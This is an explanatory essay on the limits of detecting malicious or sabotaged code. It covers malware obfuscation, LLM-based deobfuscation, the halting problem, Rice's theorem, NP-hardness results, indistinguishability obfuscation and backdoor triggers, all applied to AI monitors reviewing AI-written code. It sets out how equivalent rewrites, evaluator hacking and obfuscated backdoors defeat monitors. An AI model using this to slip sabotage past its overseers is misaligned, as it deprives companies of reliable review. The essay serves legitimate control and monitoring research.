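By these definitions, signature matching is generally sound but not complete. The proof of soundness assumes an ideal signature, which occurs in a program if and only if the program is infected. Such a signature produces no false positives, almost by definition, so the false positives of real scanners come from imperfect signatures. Signature matching is complete only for disguises that leave the signature intact, and a single harmless jump in the middle of the signature breaks it. The scanners' state machines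 allowed other commands between those of the signature, which solves the problem of inserted jumps but not of replaced commands.

The trace-based detector does better. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved that it is both sound and complete for "conservative" disguises, which keep the original memory states in the same order in the new trace but may add others in between. Many common disguises are conservative, including inserted junk code and extra jumps. Renaming variables is not conservative, and handling it requires an additional abstraction. Swapping two independent instructions also changes the sequence of states. If an analyst specifies which states matter for the harm, a detector can handle such swaps by ignoring the states in between.

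A program can have a different trace for every possible input, so the framework is mainly a way to reason about simpler detectors, not a practical scanner. Dalla Preda and colleagues used it to prove that the template detector is complete for several common disguises, and they cite the 2005 work for that detector's soundness. They also examined a third detector, by Johannes Kinder and colleagues, which describes harmful behaviour in a formal logic. They found it sound, but complete for only some of the disguises that the template detector handles.

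All these proofs assume that the detector's supporting tools are perfect. For example, a detector may need a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run, and building this map from machine code is hard. If the map is wrong, a detector with a completeness proof can still miss malware. Source code is easier to map, so the assumption is closer to true for a monitor that reviews source code.

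### Known disguises and known harm

The proofs also show that the guarantees hold only for particular classes of disguise. *Modelling Metamorphism by Abstract Interpretation*, a later paper by Dalla Preda, Giacobazzi and colleagues, calls this a major drawback of the earlier semantic methods, which rely on knowing in advance which disguises the malware uses. An expert can defeat these methods with new disguises or even simple modifications of old ones.

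The later paper proposes a way to learn how malware rewrites itself from the malware itself. Metamorphic code changes its own instructions as it runs, so an analysis can divide a run into phases, each with its own version of the code, and work out what the versions have in common. This produces a signature for the way the code changes, without anyone having to know the rewriting rules beforehand. But the method only works if the program contains the code that rewrites it, and AI-generated programs normally don't.

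Recent tools face the same problem. One modern disguise translates a program into instructions for an invented processor and includes an interpreter to run them. According to *A Core-Structure-Based Automated Analysis Tool for Commercial Virtualization Obfuscation Deobfuscation* (2026), an analysis tool that models one such interpreter in too much detail becomes dependent on that implementation. The paper's tool, VMPredator, therefore relies on a few features that these interpreters share, such as the points where the program enters and leaves them. On programs disguised with the commercial product VMProtect, it worked better than the publicly available tools in the paper's comparison. General tools can keep working after small changes to a disguise, but their designers still have to guess which features will stay the same.

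The methods also need a known harmful pattern. Walenstein and colleagues needed a copy of Evol, the trace-based detector compares a program with a particular piece of malware, and someone has to write each template. These methods can check whether a program is a variant of known harmful code, and templates can also check whether it does a specified harmful thing. None of them can check whether a program does what its owner asked for and nothing else.

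### Language models that simplify disguised code

Language models could make normalisation depend less on fixed rules, because they can recognise a familiar construction even in a slightly different form. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google uses to find malicious JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages.

CASCADE targets Obfuscator.IO, which Jiang and colleagues found to be the obfuscation tool that JavaScript malware writers use most. The tool moves a program's text strings into a shuffled table and replaces each one with a calculation that looks it up. This can also hide which browser functions the program calls, because JavaScript code can refer to a function by a text string. Older simplifiers use hand-written rules to recognise the tool's helper functions. One of them, Webcrack, failed when Jiang and colleagues wrote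 the same code in a trivially different way.

In CASCADE, Google's language model Gemini only finds the helper functions and writes none of the simplified code. It outputs the numbers of the relevant statements, and ordinary software checks that these statements depend on each other as expected. CASCADE then runs the helper functions in an isolated environment to retrieve the strings. A compiler puts the strings back into the code and replaces calculations with their results, much as in the "return 7" example.

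Jiang and colleagues tested this on about 2,900 ordinary JavaScript files, which they disguised at four levels of strength. Gemini gave an answer for 11,655 of the 11,740 disguised files, and 99.56% of its answers were correct. At the strongest level, it found the right functions in only about 96% of files, partly because some were too long for it. The compiler stage recovered an average of 945 strings and other fixed values per file in just over two seconds. It succeeded on 98.93% of files, but success meant only that the program finished within a minute without crashing, so this is weak evidence that every recovered value was right.

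Jiang and colleagues did not let the model rewrite the code, because simplifying one file can take hundreds of exact calculations and a single mistake can reverse a condition. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to simplify a program that prints "world hello", it reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote the more familiar "hello world". Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but someone would still have to check that the rewritten program is equivalent to the original, which is much harder than checking a short list of statement numbers.

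Other researchers have tested models that do all of the simplification themselves. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) is a collection of 36,260 disguised JavaScript programs with known originals and 4,515 malicious ones. Models simplified the code better than conventional tools did, in one comparison by a factor of 1.72 on the benchmark's score. They had the most trouble recovering hidden strings, which fits Google's decision to leave those calculations to a compiler. *Stage-Supervised Latent Reasoning for Single-Shot JavaScript Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier findings that models not trained for this task often produce code that looks plausible but doesn't run or no longer does the same thing. Its remedy is to train a model on the intermediate steps of a conventional simplifier.

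A monitor may not need simplified code. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) tested seven models on disguised code, both as given and after the models had tried to restore it themselves. Six of the seven were less accurate after restoring it. The stronger models did nearly as well on disguised code as on plain code, while the weaker ones were misled by errors they had introduced. If a monitor uses a strong model, it therefore seems better to show it the code as received and include any simplified version only as an extra.

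Names are especially hard to restore because renaming destroys information that the program doesn't need. In *More Context, Mixed Results*, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models on 51 Java projects in which a tool had replaced meaningful names with meaningless ones. The models were good at spotting the replaced names, with a best F1 score of 91.56% (F1 combines the share of replaced names they found with the share of their answers that were right). But they recovered at most 16.42% of the original names exactly, on a strict test that counts "logger" as wrong if the original was "log". The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in one model to make the comparison fair, so current systems might do better.

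In the same study, disguising the order in which a program's steps run did more damage than encrypting its strings, but strings were the hardest part of the JavaScript benchmark. Restoring a string takes exact calculation, whereas a model has to guess a name from its understanding of what the code is for. If it names a sabotaged function "deleteExpiredRecords", a reviewer may become less suspicious.

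Even perfect simplification would not always show whether code is sabotage. CASCADE can reveal that a script reads the browser's cookies, but not whether that access is justified. The clean-up script that deletes records after twenty days instead of thirty contains nothing to simplify, so reducing it to a standard form would not show that the number is wrong.

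## The proofs that no detector is always right

Every detector in the previous section handled some disguises and missed others. No detector can handle all of them, always finish and never make a mistake, because that would contradict a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. The proofs are short, and people often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a method that can tell, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* explains why two obvious methods fail.

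One way to find out whether a program stops is to run it and wait. If it stops, you have the answer, but a program that hasn't stopped after a million steps may still stop on the next one. Another way is to watch for repetition, since a program that returns to exactly the same state, including its memory, will repeat the same steps forever. This catches some endless programs, but a program with unlimited memory can run forever without repeating a state, for example by counting upwards.

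Whether a program halts sometimes depends on unsolved mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of a program that checks each even number above 2 and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, so the program runs forever exactly when the conjecture is true. A general method for the halting problem would therefore settle the conjecture without any number theory.

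Turing showed that there is no such method. Suppose someone had a program HALTS that took the text of any program and always gave the right answer. They could then write this program:

```
program CONTRARY:
    if HALTS(CONTRARY) = yes:
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS returns yes and stops if HALTS returns no, so HALTS is wrong either way. Everything else in CONTRARY, including getting its own text, is ordinary programming, so HALTS must be the impossible part, which means the halting problem is undecidable.

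### A virus that consults its own detector

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) uses the same trick against virus detectors. It defines a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Cohen imagined a program that runs a supposedly perfect detector, D, on itself and infects other programs only if D finds it harmless. If D flags the program, the program infects nothing, so the flag is a false positive. If D passes it, the program infects others, so D has missed a virus.

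Cohen used the same trick to show that no checker can always tell whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Suppose each variant runs the checker on the pair. If the checker labels them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so the checker is wrong. If it labels them different, neither prints anything, so they behave identically and the checker is wrong again.

This also rules out a perfect normaliser. If a normaliser always finished, and reduced two programs to the same text exactly when they were equivalent, anyone could test two programs for equivalence by normalising both and comparing the results. The normaliser that Walenstein and colleagues built for Evol doesn't conflict with this, because it only had to match programs connected by that virus's 55 rewriting rules, and those rules don't connect most equivalent programs.

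Cohen's program looks contrived, and an attacker can write it only with access to the detector. Keeping a company's monitor secret makes the program harder to write, but the theorem still holds because the program exists whether or not anyone knows how to write it. For AI, the construction may be less contrived than it looks. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies it to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and must get them past a gate, and describes it as the formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking".

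### From a harm detector to a halting detector

Evans gives another proof that doesn't need a program written with knowledge of its detector. The proof is a reduction, which shows that a solution to one problem would also solve another problem that has no solution. Evans uses infecting a file as the harmful action, but any other would work, such as deleting a company's customer database.

1. Take any program P, and suppose you want to know whether it halts.
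2. Write a new program Q that first runs P and then deletes the database.
3. If P halts, Q goes on to the deletion. If P runs forever, Q never gets that far.
4. Q is therefore harmful exactly when P halts, so a perfect harm detector, given Q, would tell you whether P halts.

No program can do this for every P, so there is no perfect harm detector. The proof doesn't require running Q. In Pérez-Acle's example, P is a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and the program takes a forbidden action if the search finds one. The program passed every test that ran it for up to a million steps, but a detector that could show that it never takes that action would have proved the conjecture.

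Step 4 has a gap because P itself may be harmful. If P deletes the database and then loops forever, the detector correctly flags Q, and you would wrongly conclude that P halts. Evans fixes this by changing P before building Q, so that P writes to temporary copies of files instead of the real ones. The changed P halts exactly when the original does, but it cannot damage anything real. The deletion added at the end still acts on the real database, so Q is now harmful only if P halts.

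The argument in Evans's essay is sound once the word "not" is removed from both of its formulas for HALTS. The formulas make HALTS the opposite of the detector's answer, but P halts in any program the detector flags, so the two answers should be the same.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved a result that covers every kind of program behaviour. It implies that any test that always finishes and gives equivalent programs the same verdict must flag either every program or none. Programs are equivalent here if they give the same result on every possible input, counting running forever as a result.

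The proof is another reduction. Suppose a test always finishes, treats equivalent programs alike, and flags some programs but not others. Let IDLE be a program that loops forever and produces nothing, and suppose for now that the test passes it. The test must flag some other program, BAD. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then behaves exactly like BAD. If P halts, the new program is equivalent to BAD, so the test flags it. If P runs forever, the new program is equivalent to IDLE, so the test passes it. The test would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the test flags IDLE instead, the same argument works with BAD replaced by a program that the test passes.

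This proof works for any definition of harm, and the test doesn't have to be right about harm as long as it gives equivalent programs the same verdict. So any monitor that always gives a verdict, but not the same one for every program, must give different verdicts to at least two equivalent programs. This applies to AI monitors as much as to scanners, and it means no useful monitor can be completely immune to rewriting.

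The theorem doesn't establish how easy such a pair is to find. Pairs that fool a signature scanner are very easy to find, as the loop and the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to n show, but for a much better monitor the pairs might only involve programs that nobody would ever write.

Rice's theorem covers questions about what a program does. Questions about its text, such as whether it contains a certain word or has fewer than a hundred lines, are often easy to answer. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two examples of questions about AI agents that the theorem covers: whether an agent uses only approved interfaces to other software, and whether it stays within its refund limit. A monitor can't reliably answer the first question by searching the code for the name of a forbidden interface, because a program can mention an interface it never uses or assemble the name of one while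 it runs.

### One virus that defeats every detector

Cohen's argument starts with a detector and finds a virus that it gets wrong. Another detector may handle that virus correctly. Cohen therefore thought that every virus could be detected by some scheme, but that no single scheme could detect them all. The earlier text Cohen (1984) also makes this point, in *Cure of Computer Viruses*.

In 2000, David Chess and Steve White described a virus that no detector can catch in every copy without also raising false alarms. 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains how it works. Each copy of the virus contains a small subroutine that decides whether the copy quits or spreads. When a copy spreads, it replaces this subroutine with a random program. This can be any program, including one that runs your detector on the copy and quits if the detector flags it. The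 detector is wrong about such a copy either way, because the copy quits and is harmless if flagged, and spreads if not.

This result concerns the easiest of a monitor's tasks, recognising variants of something it already has a sample of. But Chess and White drew only a modest practical conclusion, that having a copy of a virus isn't always enough to build a detector for it without false positives. A scanner could still flag every program that has the virus's outer frame, whatever the subroutine contains. It would catch every copy, and its false alarms would be programs that look just like the virus but never spread, which few computer owners would mind losing.

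### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem applies to tests that always answer yes or no, and to programs in a general-purpose language with no limit on how long they run. It rules out a perfect detector only under these conditions, so designers of a monitor can drop any of them or accept an imperfect one.

Most real monitors are built to tolerate some errors. Cohen was willing to flag many harmless programs and miss some viruses to catch many others. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that if a rule is undecidable, any filter that enforces it makes infinitely many mistakes, provided the AI system it filters can produce any text. If there were only finitely many mistakes, someone could list them, correct the filter's verdict on each, and have a perfect filter, which undecidability rules out. But infinitely many mistakes can still be a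 tiny share of all verdicts, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a trillion but only one in every trillion is. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem gives no minimum for the average error.

Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". This is more encouraging for accidental bugs than for sabotage, because a saboteur may be looking for exactly the cases that the monitor gets wrong. Random programs also don't look much like the code an AI system writes for a company.

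A monitor can also answer "don't know". It can then be right every time it does give a verdict, because it abstains on the hard cases. Pérez-Acle works out which verdicts such a monitor can hope to reach if it has unlimited time and must back them with evidence that a machine can check:

| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
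| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running the program long enough exposes any violation of the first rule. The second rule is harder to check because a program may leak a secret by publishing less when the secret is 1 than when it is 0. An observer can't tell whether a silent program has finished or is just slow. Violations of the third rule resemble a common form of sabotage, in which a program leaves out something it should do. Without a deadline, an observer can't tell a missing answer from a late one. Real specifications can avoid this problem by setting a deadline, such as requiring a backup by three o'clock every night.

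Rewriting can still change the verdict of a monitor that abstains. If a company treats "don't know" as a rejection, the test again has two verdicts, so Rice's theorem applies and the monitor must sometimes clear one version of a program and reject an equivalent one. This can be useful, because an honest generator whose code gets a "don't know" can rewrite it more plainly until the monitor is able to clear it. The company can go further and refuse all code that comes without a proof. But abstaining limits what the monitor can decide. According to *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), an AI verifier that is accurate and trusted, in the paper's technical sense, cannot also match human reasoning at deciding what programs do.

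Restricting the language is another possibility. Cohen noted that a system that can only display files can't be infected, but programmers couldn't use such a system to do their work. Allowing only programs that always stop is a milder restriction, but it isn't enough by itself. For example, a program could ask for a number n, run another program P for n steps, and delete the database if P has finished by then. This program always stops, but whether any n triggers the deletion depends on whether P halts, which is undecidable. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, a monitor can try them all.

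Two 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so a computer that tested a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years to test them all.

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorems don't apply to them. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, and if it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one and will never stop. Evans uses the example of a very small computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits, which has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states. Evans's essay describes this as an 81-digit number, but it has 39,457 digits, so waiting for a repeat is even less practical than the essay suggests.

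A more practical question is whether a program does something forbidden within a time limit of T steps. This is decidable, because a monitor can run the program for T steps and see. But Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs. Checking can therefore be very slow even with a limit, and many such questions are NP-complete or harder.

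Finally, a monitor can make a program safe without determining whether it is harmful. The repair in Evans's proof changes any program, harmful or not, so that it can't damage real files. Applying the repair to every program would also stop useful ones from saving their work. More selective versions block certain actions while the program runs.

### What Rice's theorem means for AI

Hardly anyone disputes the theorem itself, but researchers draw very different conclusions from it about AI.

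Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to filters on the output of language models. If an AI company wants a filter to block all code except code whose behaviour it has deemed acceptable, the filter must judge each program by what it does, so by the theorem it can't be right about every program. They acknowledged that the result "does not technically apply" to real computers, which have limited memory. But they thought a general check would still be hard to build in practice, and pointed to the long struggle against malware writers who try to evade detection. This is a fairly cautious reading, and the record of virus scanners supports it.

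Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes much further. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that the safety of a truly general AI system is structurally impossible to verify, so better tools will not help. It uses Rice's theorem to rule out a verifier that works for every system when inputs are unlimited. A verifier can check any single finite machine, but the paper uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to rule out a general method for deciding whether a property holds across all finite configurations. The paper also argues that if the system can modify itself, no general method can determine in advance whether the next version will still be safe. Adding a second AI system to supervise the first would not solve the problem, according to the paper, because the supervisor would have to be just as general and would need to be verified too.

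*The Two Boundaries* (2026) similarly argues from Rice's theorem that governing AI by judging its behaviour must fail. It adds that checking agents with bounded behaviour is possible in principle but takes too much computation. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) makes the weaker claim that the guarantees of automated code review "can never be total", which is correct as long as it concerns arbitrary programs.

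The strong claim confuses a method that works for every system with a check of one particular system. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system is checkable in principle, and that no theorem can settle whether a particular deployed system will go wrong. Similarly, a code monitor judges one particular change, and the company can reject that change if the monitor can't reach a verdict. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) argues that undecidability doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, and cites existing software with such proofs.

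The argument about supervisors is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the supervisor has to work out for itself what the other system will do. If the supervised system has to supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, and a proof checker can be far simpler than the system whose proofs it checks. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That is a real drawback, but a company may be willing to accept it. The strong claim is strongest for an AI system that keeps rewriting itself without waiting for anyone to check the new version.

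Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no method can verify every AI system, but argue that developers could instead build systems that are sure to have the desired property. They would start with a few components proved to have it, and combine them only by operations proved to preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way. One of their examples is a neural network that should output a probability but might produce any number. Adding a final step that forces the output to lie between 0 and 1 fixes this, whatever the rest of the network does.

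Melo and colleagues generalise this with a judge, a function that checks each output and replaces anything it rejects with a safe default. The judge needs an output to check, so the AI system has to halt. One pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, but an agent that calls a language model in a loop may not, so they want a built-in limit that forces it to stop. They admit that this makes alignment checkable without ensuring it, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

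Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction to halting machines doesn't solve the problem, because a guarantee for one configuration doesn't extend to later ones that the system changes itself into. This objection is fair if the system can change itself in any way, but it has little force if the system can change only by the approved operations, since those preserve the property.

The judge faces a different difficulty when the generator writes code, because a generator that always halts can still write a program that might not. To decide whether that program is harmful, the judge has to work out what it does, and Rice's theorem applies to that task. Amer and colleagues show that if the generator can produce any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A judge can therefore perfectly enforce a rule such as "the code contains no calls that aren't on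 this list", if it can read the calls off the text, but not "the code never leaks the customer database" for programs in general.

The other half of the proposal, building from proven parts, applies better to code. A company could let the generator combine only approved components. It would still need to prove that the combinations are safe, because a component that reads customer records and another that sends e-mail may each be safe alone but leak the records when combined.

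When no filter can enforce a rule perfectly, Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate and the kind of use and adversary it applies to. This is sensible, but the adversary is hard to specify when it is a generator that may be more capable than anything the company has tested its monitor against.

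## How hard detection stays when programs and time are limited

Rice's theorem no longer applies once programs and their running times are limited. A monitor can then answer most questions in principle, but it may take far too long. Researchers measure this difficulty by comparing detection with a well-known problem about logical formulas.

### Satisfiability

The satisfiability problem is to find out whether a logical formula can be true. In this formula, A, B, C and D are each either true or false:

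(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and (B or C or D)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true only if all three clauses are. If A and D are true and B and C are false, A makes the first clause true and D makes the other two true, so the formula is satisfiable. Four variables have only 16 combinations of true and false, so you could check them all by hand. A hundred variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

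Programs called SAT solvers skip most of the combinations and handle many large formulas quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into it. Researchers prove that a new problem is just as hard by using a reduction, as in the proofs about halting. They show that a fast method for the new problem would also be a fast method for satisfiability.

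### A virus that tests a formula as it spreads

In 2003, Spinellis published such a reduction in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete*. Like Chess and White's result, it concerns recognising variants of a known virus, but it assumes the virus has limited length. If the virus never changed, detection would be quick, because searching a file for a fixed pattern takes at most as many steps as the combined length of the file and the pattern.

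Spinellis's virus contains a formula, a counter that starts at 0 and a marker that starts as "false". Each time it copies itself, it reads the counter's binary digits as a combination of true and false values and tries them in the formula. If the formula is true, the marker becomes "true" and stays that way. The counter then goes up by 1. With the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", this happens:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Marker in the next copy |
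|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations, the counter is at 4 and the marker is "true". Suppose a detector has to decide whether a program with this formula, a counter of 4 and the marker "true" descends from the original virus. It does only if some combination of values makes the formula true. So a detector that was always right and fast, for any formula in the virus, could also solve satisfiability quickly.

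A user is unlikely to meet the hard cases. With a hundred variables, the virus would have to copy itself 2¹⁰⁰ times to reach the end of its counter, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion copies per second. Spinellis also pointed out that a "good-enough" detector could ignore the marker and the counter and flag every program with this structure. Such a detector would be fast, and its only false positives would be programs that the original virus would never have produced. Those programs also copy themselves, so few users would object to having them flagged.

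Spinellis was less sure that such shortcuts would keep working as viruses changed more of their code. The patterns that stay constant get shorter, and short patterns also turn up by chance. For example, an 18-gigabyte disk full of music probably contains any given four-byte pattern.

### Shuffled blocks with two exits

*Code obfuscation techniques for metamorphic viruses* (Borello and Mé, 2008) extended the result to a class of metamorphic viruses. Such a virus cuts its code into blocks, shuffles them, and ends each block with a choice between two possible next blocks. Only one of the two continues the original program, and the virus computes which one when it runs. Borello and Mé proved that deciding whether a program is a rearrangement of this kind is NP-complete. The proof assumes that every path through the program can run, a common simplification in tools that analyse code without running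 it.

A fragment of the virus MetaPHOR, also known as Simile, illustrates the problem. Researchers cut it into five blocks and added two useless ones, which gave 64 possible combinations of choices. Of the 16 they worked through, seven looped forever, six ended in an error, two gave a wrong result and only one behaved like the original.

A monitor that runs the program doesn't have to solve this puzzle, because running the program settles the choices. Existing viruses couldn't use the method directly, since they would have to undo it to read their own code. An AI generator wouldn't have this limitation. Borello and Mé acknowledged that their result was about nearly perfect detection, whereas real scanners can accept some false positives.

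### From undecidable to merely hard

An NP-completeness result can also be good news, because it means the problem is at least decidable. In *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (2013), Bueno, Compton and colleagues argued that malware researchers had been too quick to call their problems undecidable, since real attackers have limited memory and time.

Bueno and colleagues studied unpacking, in which a program decompresses or decrypts hidden code and then runs it. They asked whether a detector can always determine if a program will unpack on some input:

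| Limit on the program | Can a detector always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Limited memory and input size | Yes, but their method would take far longer than the lifetime of the universe |
| Limited running time | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |

The problem stays hard under a time limit because a program may unpack only on certain inputs, and the detector has to consider all of them. To prove this, Bueno and colleagues described a program that reads true and false values and unpacks only if they satisfy a given formula. Finding an input that makes it unpack means solving the satisfiability problem. A monitor faces the same difficulty with sabotage that depends on a rare input.

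They took encouragement from chip designers, who had been working on similarly hard problems for thirty years. Chip designers use programs called model checkers to prove that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. In the early 1980s, model checkers could handle circuits with about 16 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit. By 2013 they could handle about 5,000, even though a circuit of that size has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Some of the progress came from treating large groups of states as a unit or leaving out details that didn't matter. One method looked only for bugs that appear within a few steps, so it could miss others.

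This is good evidence that NP-complete problems can often be solved in practice. It is weaker evidence that monitors can catch sabotage, because chip designers don't deliberately make their circuits hard to check. They also know which states are forbidden, while the owner of a codebase may never have written down what the code must not do.

### Testing the engine behind a hardness proof

Venkatachalam and Stamp tested how well viruses covered by such a proof evade detection in practice. They built the rewriting engine that Borello and Mé had described, with an average of six instructions per block, and used it to make 200 variants of one virus. Scanners from McAfee and Avast recognised the original but not the variants.

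Venkatachalam and Stamp then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that in this case learned which types of instruction, such as "add" or "jump", tend to follow which. They trained it on 160 of the variants and used it to score the other 40, along with 40 normal programs. They did this five times, leaving out a different 40 variants each time, and could always choose a cut-off score that separated all the variants from all the normal programs. This was still possible in a comparison that included 40 unrelated viruses, even though some of those scored well above every normal program.

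Worst-case hardness evidently doesn't make typical output hard to recognise. The proof is about a detector that has to be right about every program, including any constructed to be difficult. The engine only shuffled blocks at random and inserted some useless instructions. The statistical model also had an easier task because it didn't have to determine the order in which the blocks ran. Venkatachalam and Stamp noted that their result doesn't contradict the proof, which depends on a much narrower definition of "static analysis" than usual. Their model counts as static analysis by most definitions, because it examines programs without running them.

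However, the test was small. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of normal programs has about a one-in-eight chance of making no mistakes on 40 of them. Venkatachalam and Stamp also chose the cut-off after seeing the scores. The normal programs all came from one collection, Cygwin, and the viruses from a virus-making kit that writes assembly code, so the model may have partly learned to tell those two kinds of code apart. Venkatachalam and Stamp also cite later work in which another engine evaded both signatures and this type of model.

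Even a reliable detector of this type would be of limited use on AI-written code. It identifies the engine that produced a program, and if the same AI system writes the honest and the sabotaged code, both may have the same statistical pattern.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Cryptographers want disguises that are hard to see through in practically every case, and the most important of these is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which turns a program into an equivalent one. *On The Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation* (Asharov, Ephraim and colleagues, 2018) states iO's guarantee for circuits, which are networks of logic gates. If two circuits compute the same function and have the same size, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can identify which one it was noticeably more often than guessing would.

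Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides a program's original form without changing its behaviour. Vitalik (2026) describes it in *Obfuscation* as "hiding the code, not the data". Suppose two programs add up the numbers from 1 to n, one with a loop and the other with a formula. The shorter one is padded so that their sizes match, and the inputs are limited to those on which they agree. If someone obfuscates one of the programs, a monitor can run the result and get the right sums, but it can't tell which version was the source.

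Cryptographers first hoped for a stronger guarantee, that an obfuscated program would reveal nothing except its answers. A 2001 result showed this is impossible in general. Anyone who has a program's code can do things that someone who only sees its answers can't, such as giving the program its own code as input.

A perfect normaliser would also be an indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) scheme, because if it reduced all equivalent programs to the same text, that text couldn't reveal which program it came from. A monitor doesn't need to know the original program, since it should give equivalent programs the same verdict. However, it may be unable to tell from an obfuscated program's text what the program will do on untested inputs.

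Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) currently requires far too much computation to be practical for ordinary software. According to *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026), the most conservative schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposed a much more efficient scheme, which replaces repeated encryption for each input bit with matrix multiplication, but Vitalik still considered it infeasible in July 2026. Zero Knowledge's podcast summary, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The 2026 plan in PSE's *Machina iO*, an Ethereum Foundation research project, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a goal.

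Some of the overhead of obfuscation may be unavoidable. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) proved that any efficient obfuscation scheme must enlarge some circuits of s gates by an amount at least proportional to s/log s. The proof assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm, even a randomized one. Lu and colleagues note that if they did, there would be a scheme that added no gates.

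Security is uncertain too. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) point out that all current lattice-based schemes, the main hope for resisting quantum computers, rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. Another approach, local mixing, adds junk gates, shuffles the circuit and repeatedly replaces small parts with equivalent ones, much as metamorphic viruses did with instructions. Local mixing has no proof of security, and Vitalik (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, calls it "a wild and risky bet".

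### Detecting a hidden trigger

The guarantee of iO covers equivalent programs, and a sabotaged program is not equivalent to the honest one. But Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved that iO can still help to hide the difference. They studied backdoors, which are changes that make a function misbehave on a rare input called the trigger. They described detection as a game:

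1. The attacker chooses an honest function that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw picks the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger and agrees with the honest function on almost all inputs.
4. The defender gets either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender sees the function's full code and only has to judge one input, like a monitor that checks each input as it arrives. The trigger must be drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it could take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the honest one, so the defender could only guess.

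With unlimited computing time, the defender can nearly always win if the backdoored function disagrees with the honest one rarely enough. The defender trains several new functions on random samples of the suspect function's answers and lets them vote on the input it has to judge. Even if the suspect function is backdoored, the samples seldom include any inputs on which it is wrong, so the vote usually predicts the honest answer. The defender flags the input if the suspect function's answer differs from the vote. This works reliably only if the share of inputs on which the honest and backdoored functions disagree is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of answers.

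With limited time, the method still works for functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but not for circuits in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and some other standard cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when the two functions differ on only one input. In outline, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and changes one of them. The changed answer looks as random as the correct one, and obfuscation hides that the program treats this input specially.

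Simpler kinds of program are much easier to defend. A decision tree runs its input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. Suppose two trees disagree on at most one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) inputs. A trigger, meaning an input on which they disagree, must then go through at least 20 questions in one of the trees. If the honest tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of going through that many questions in it. So the defender only needs to count the questions, and an input that goes through 20 or more is probably the trigger.

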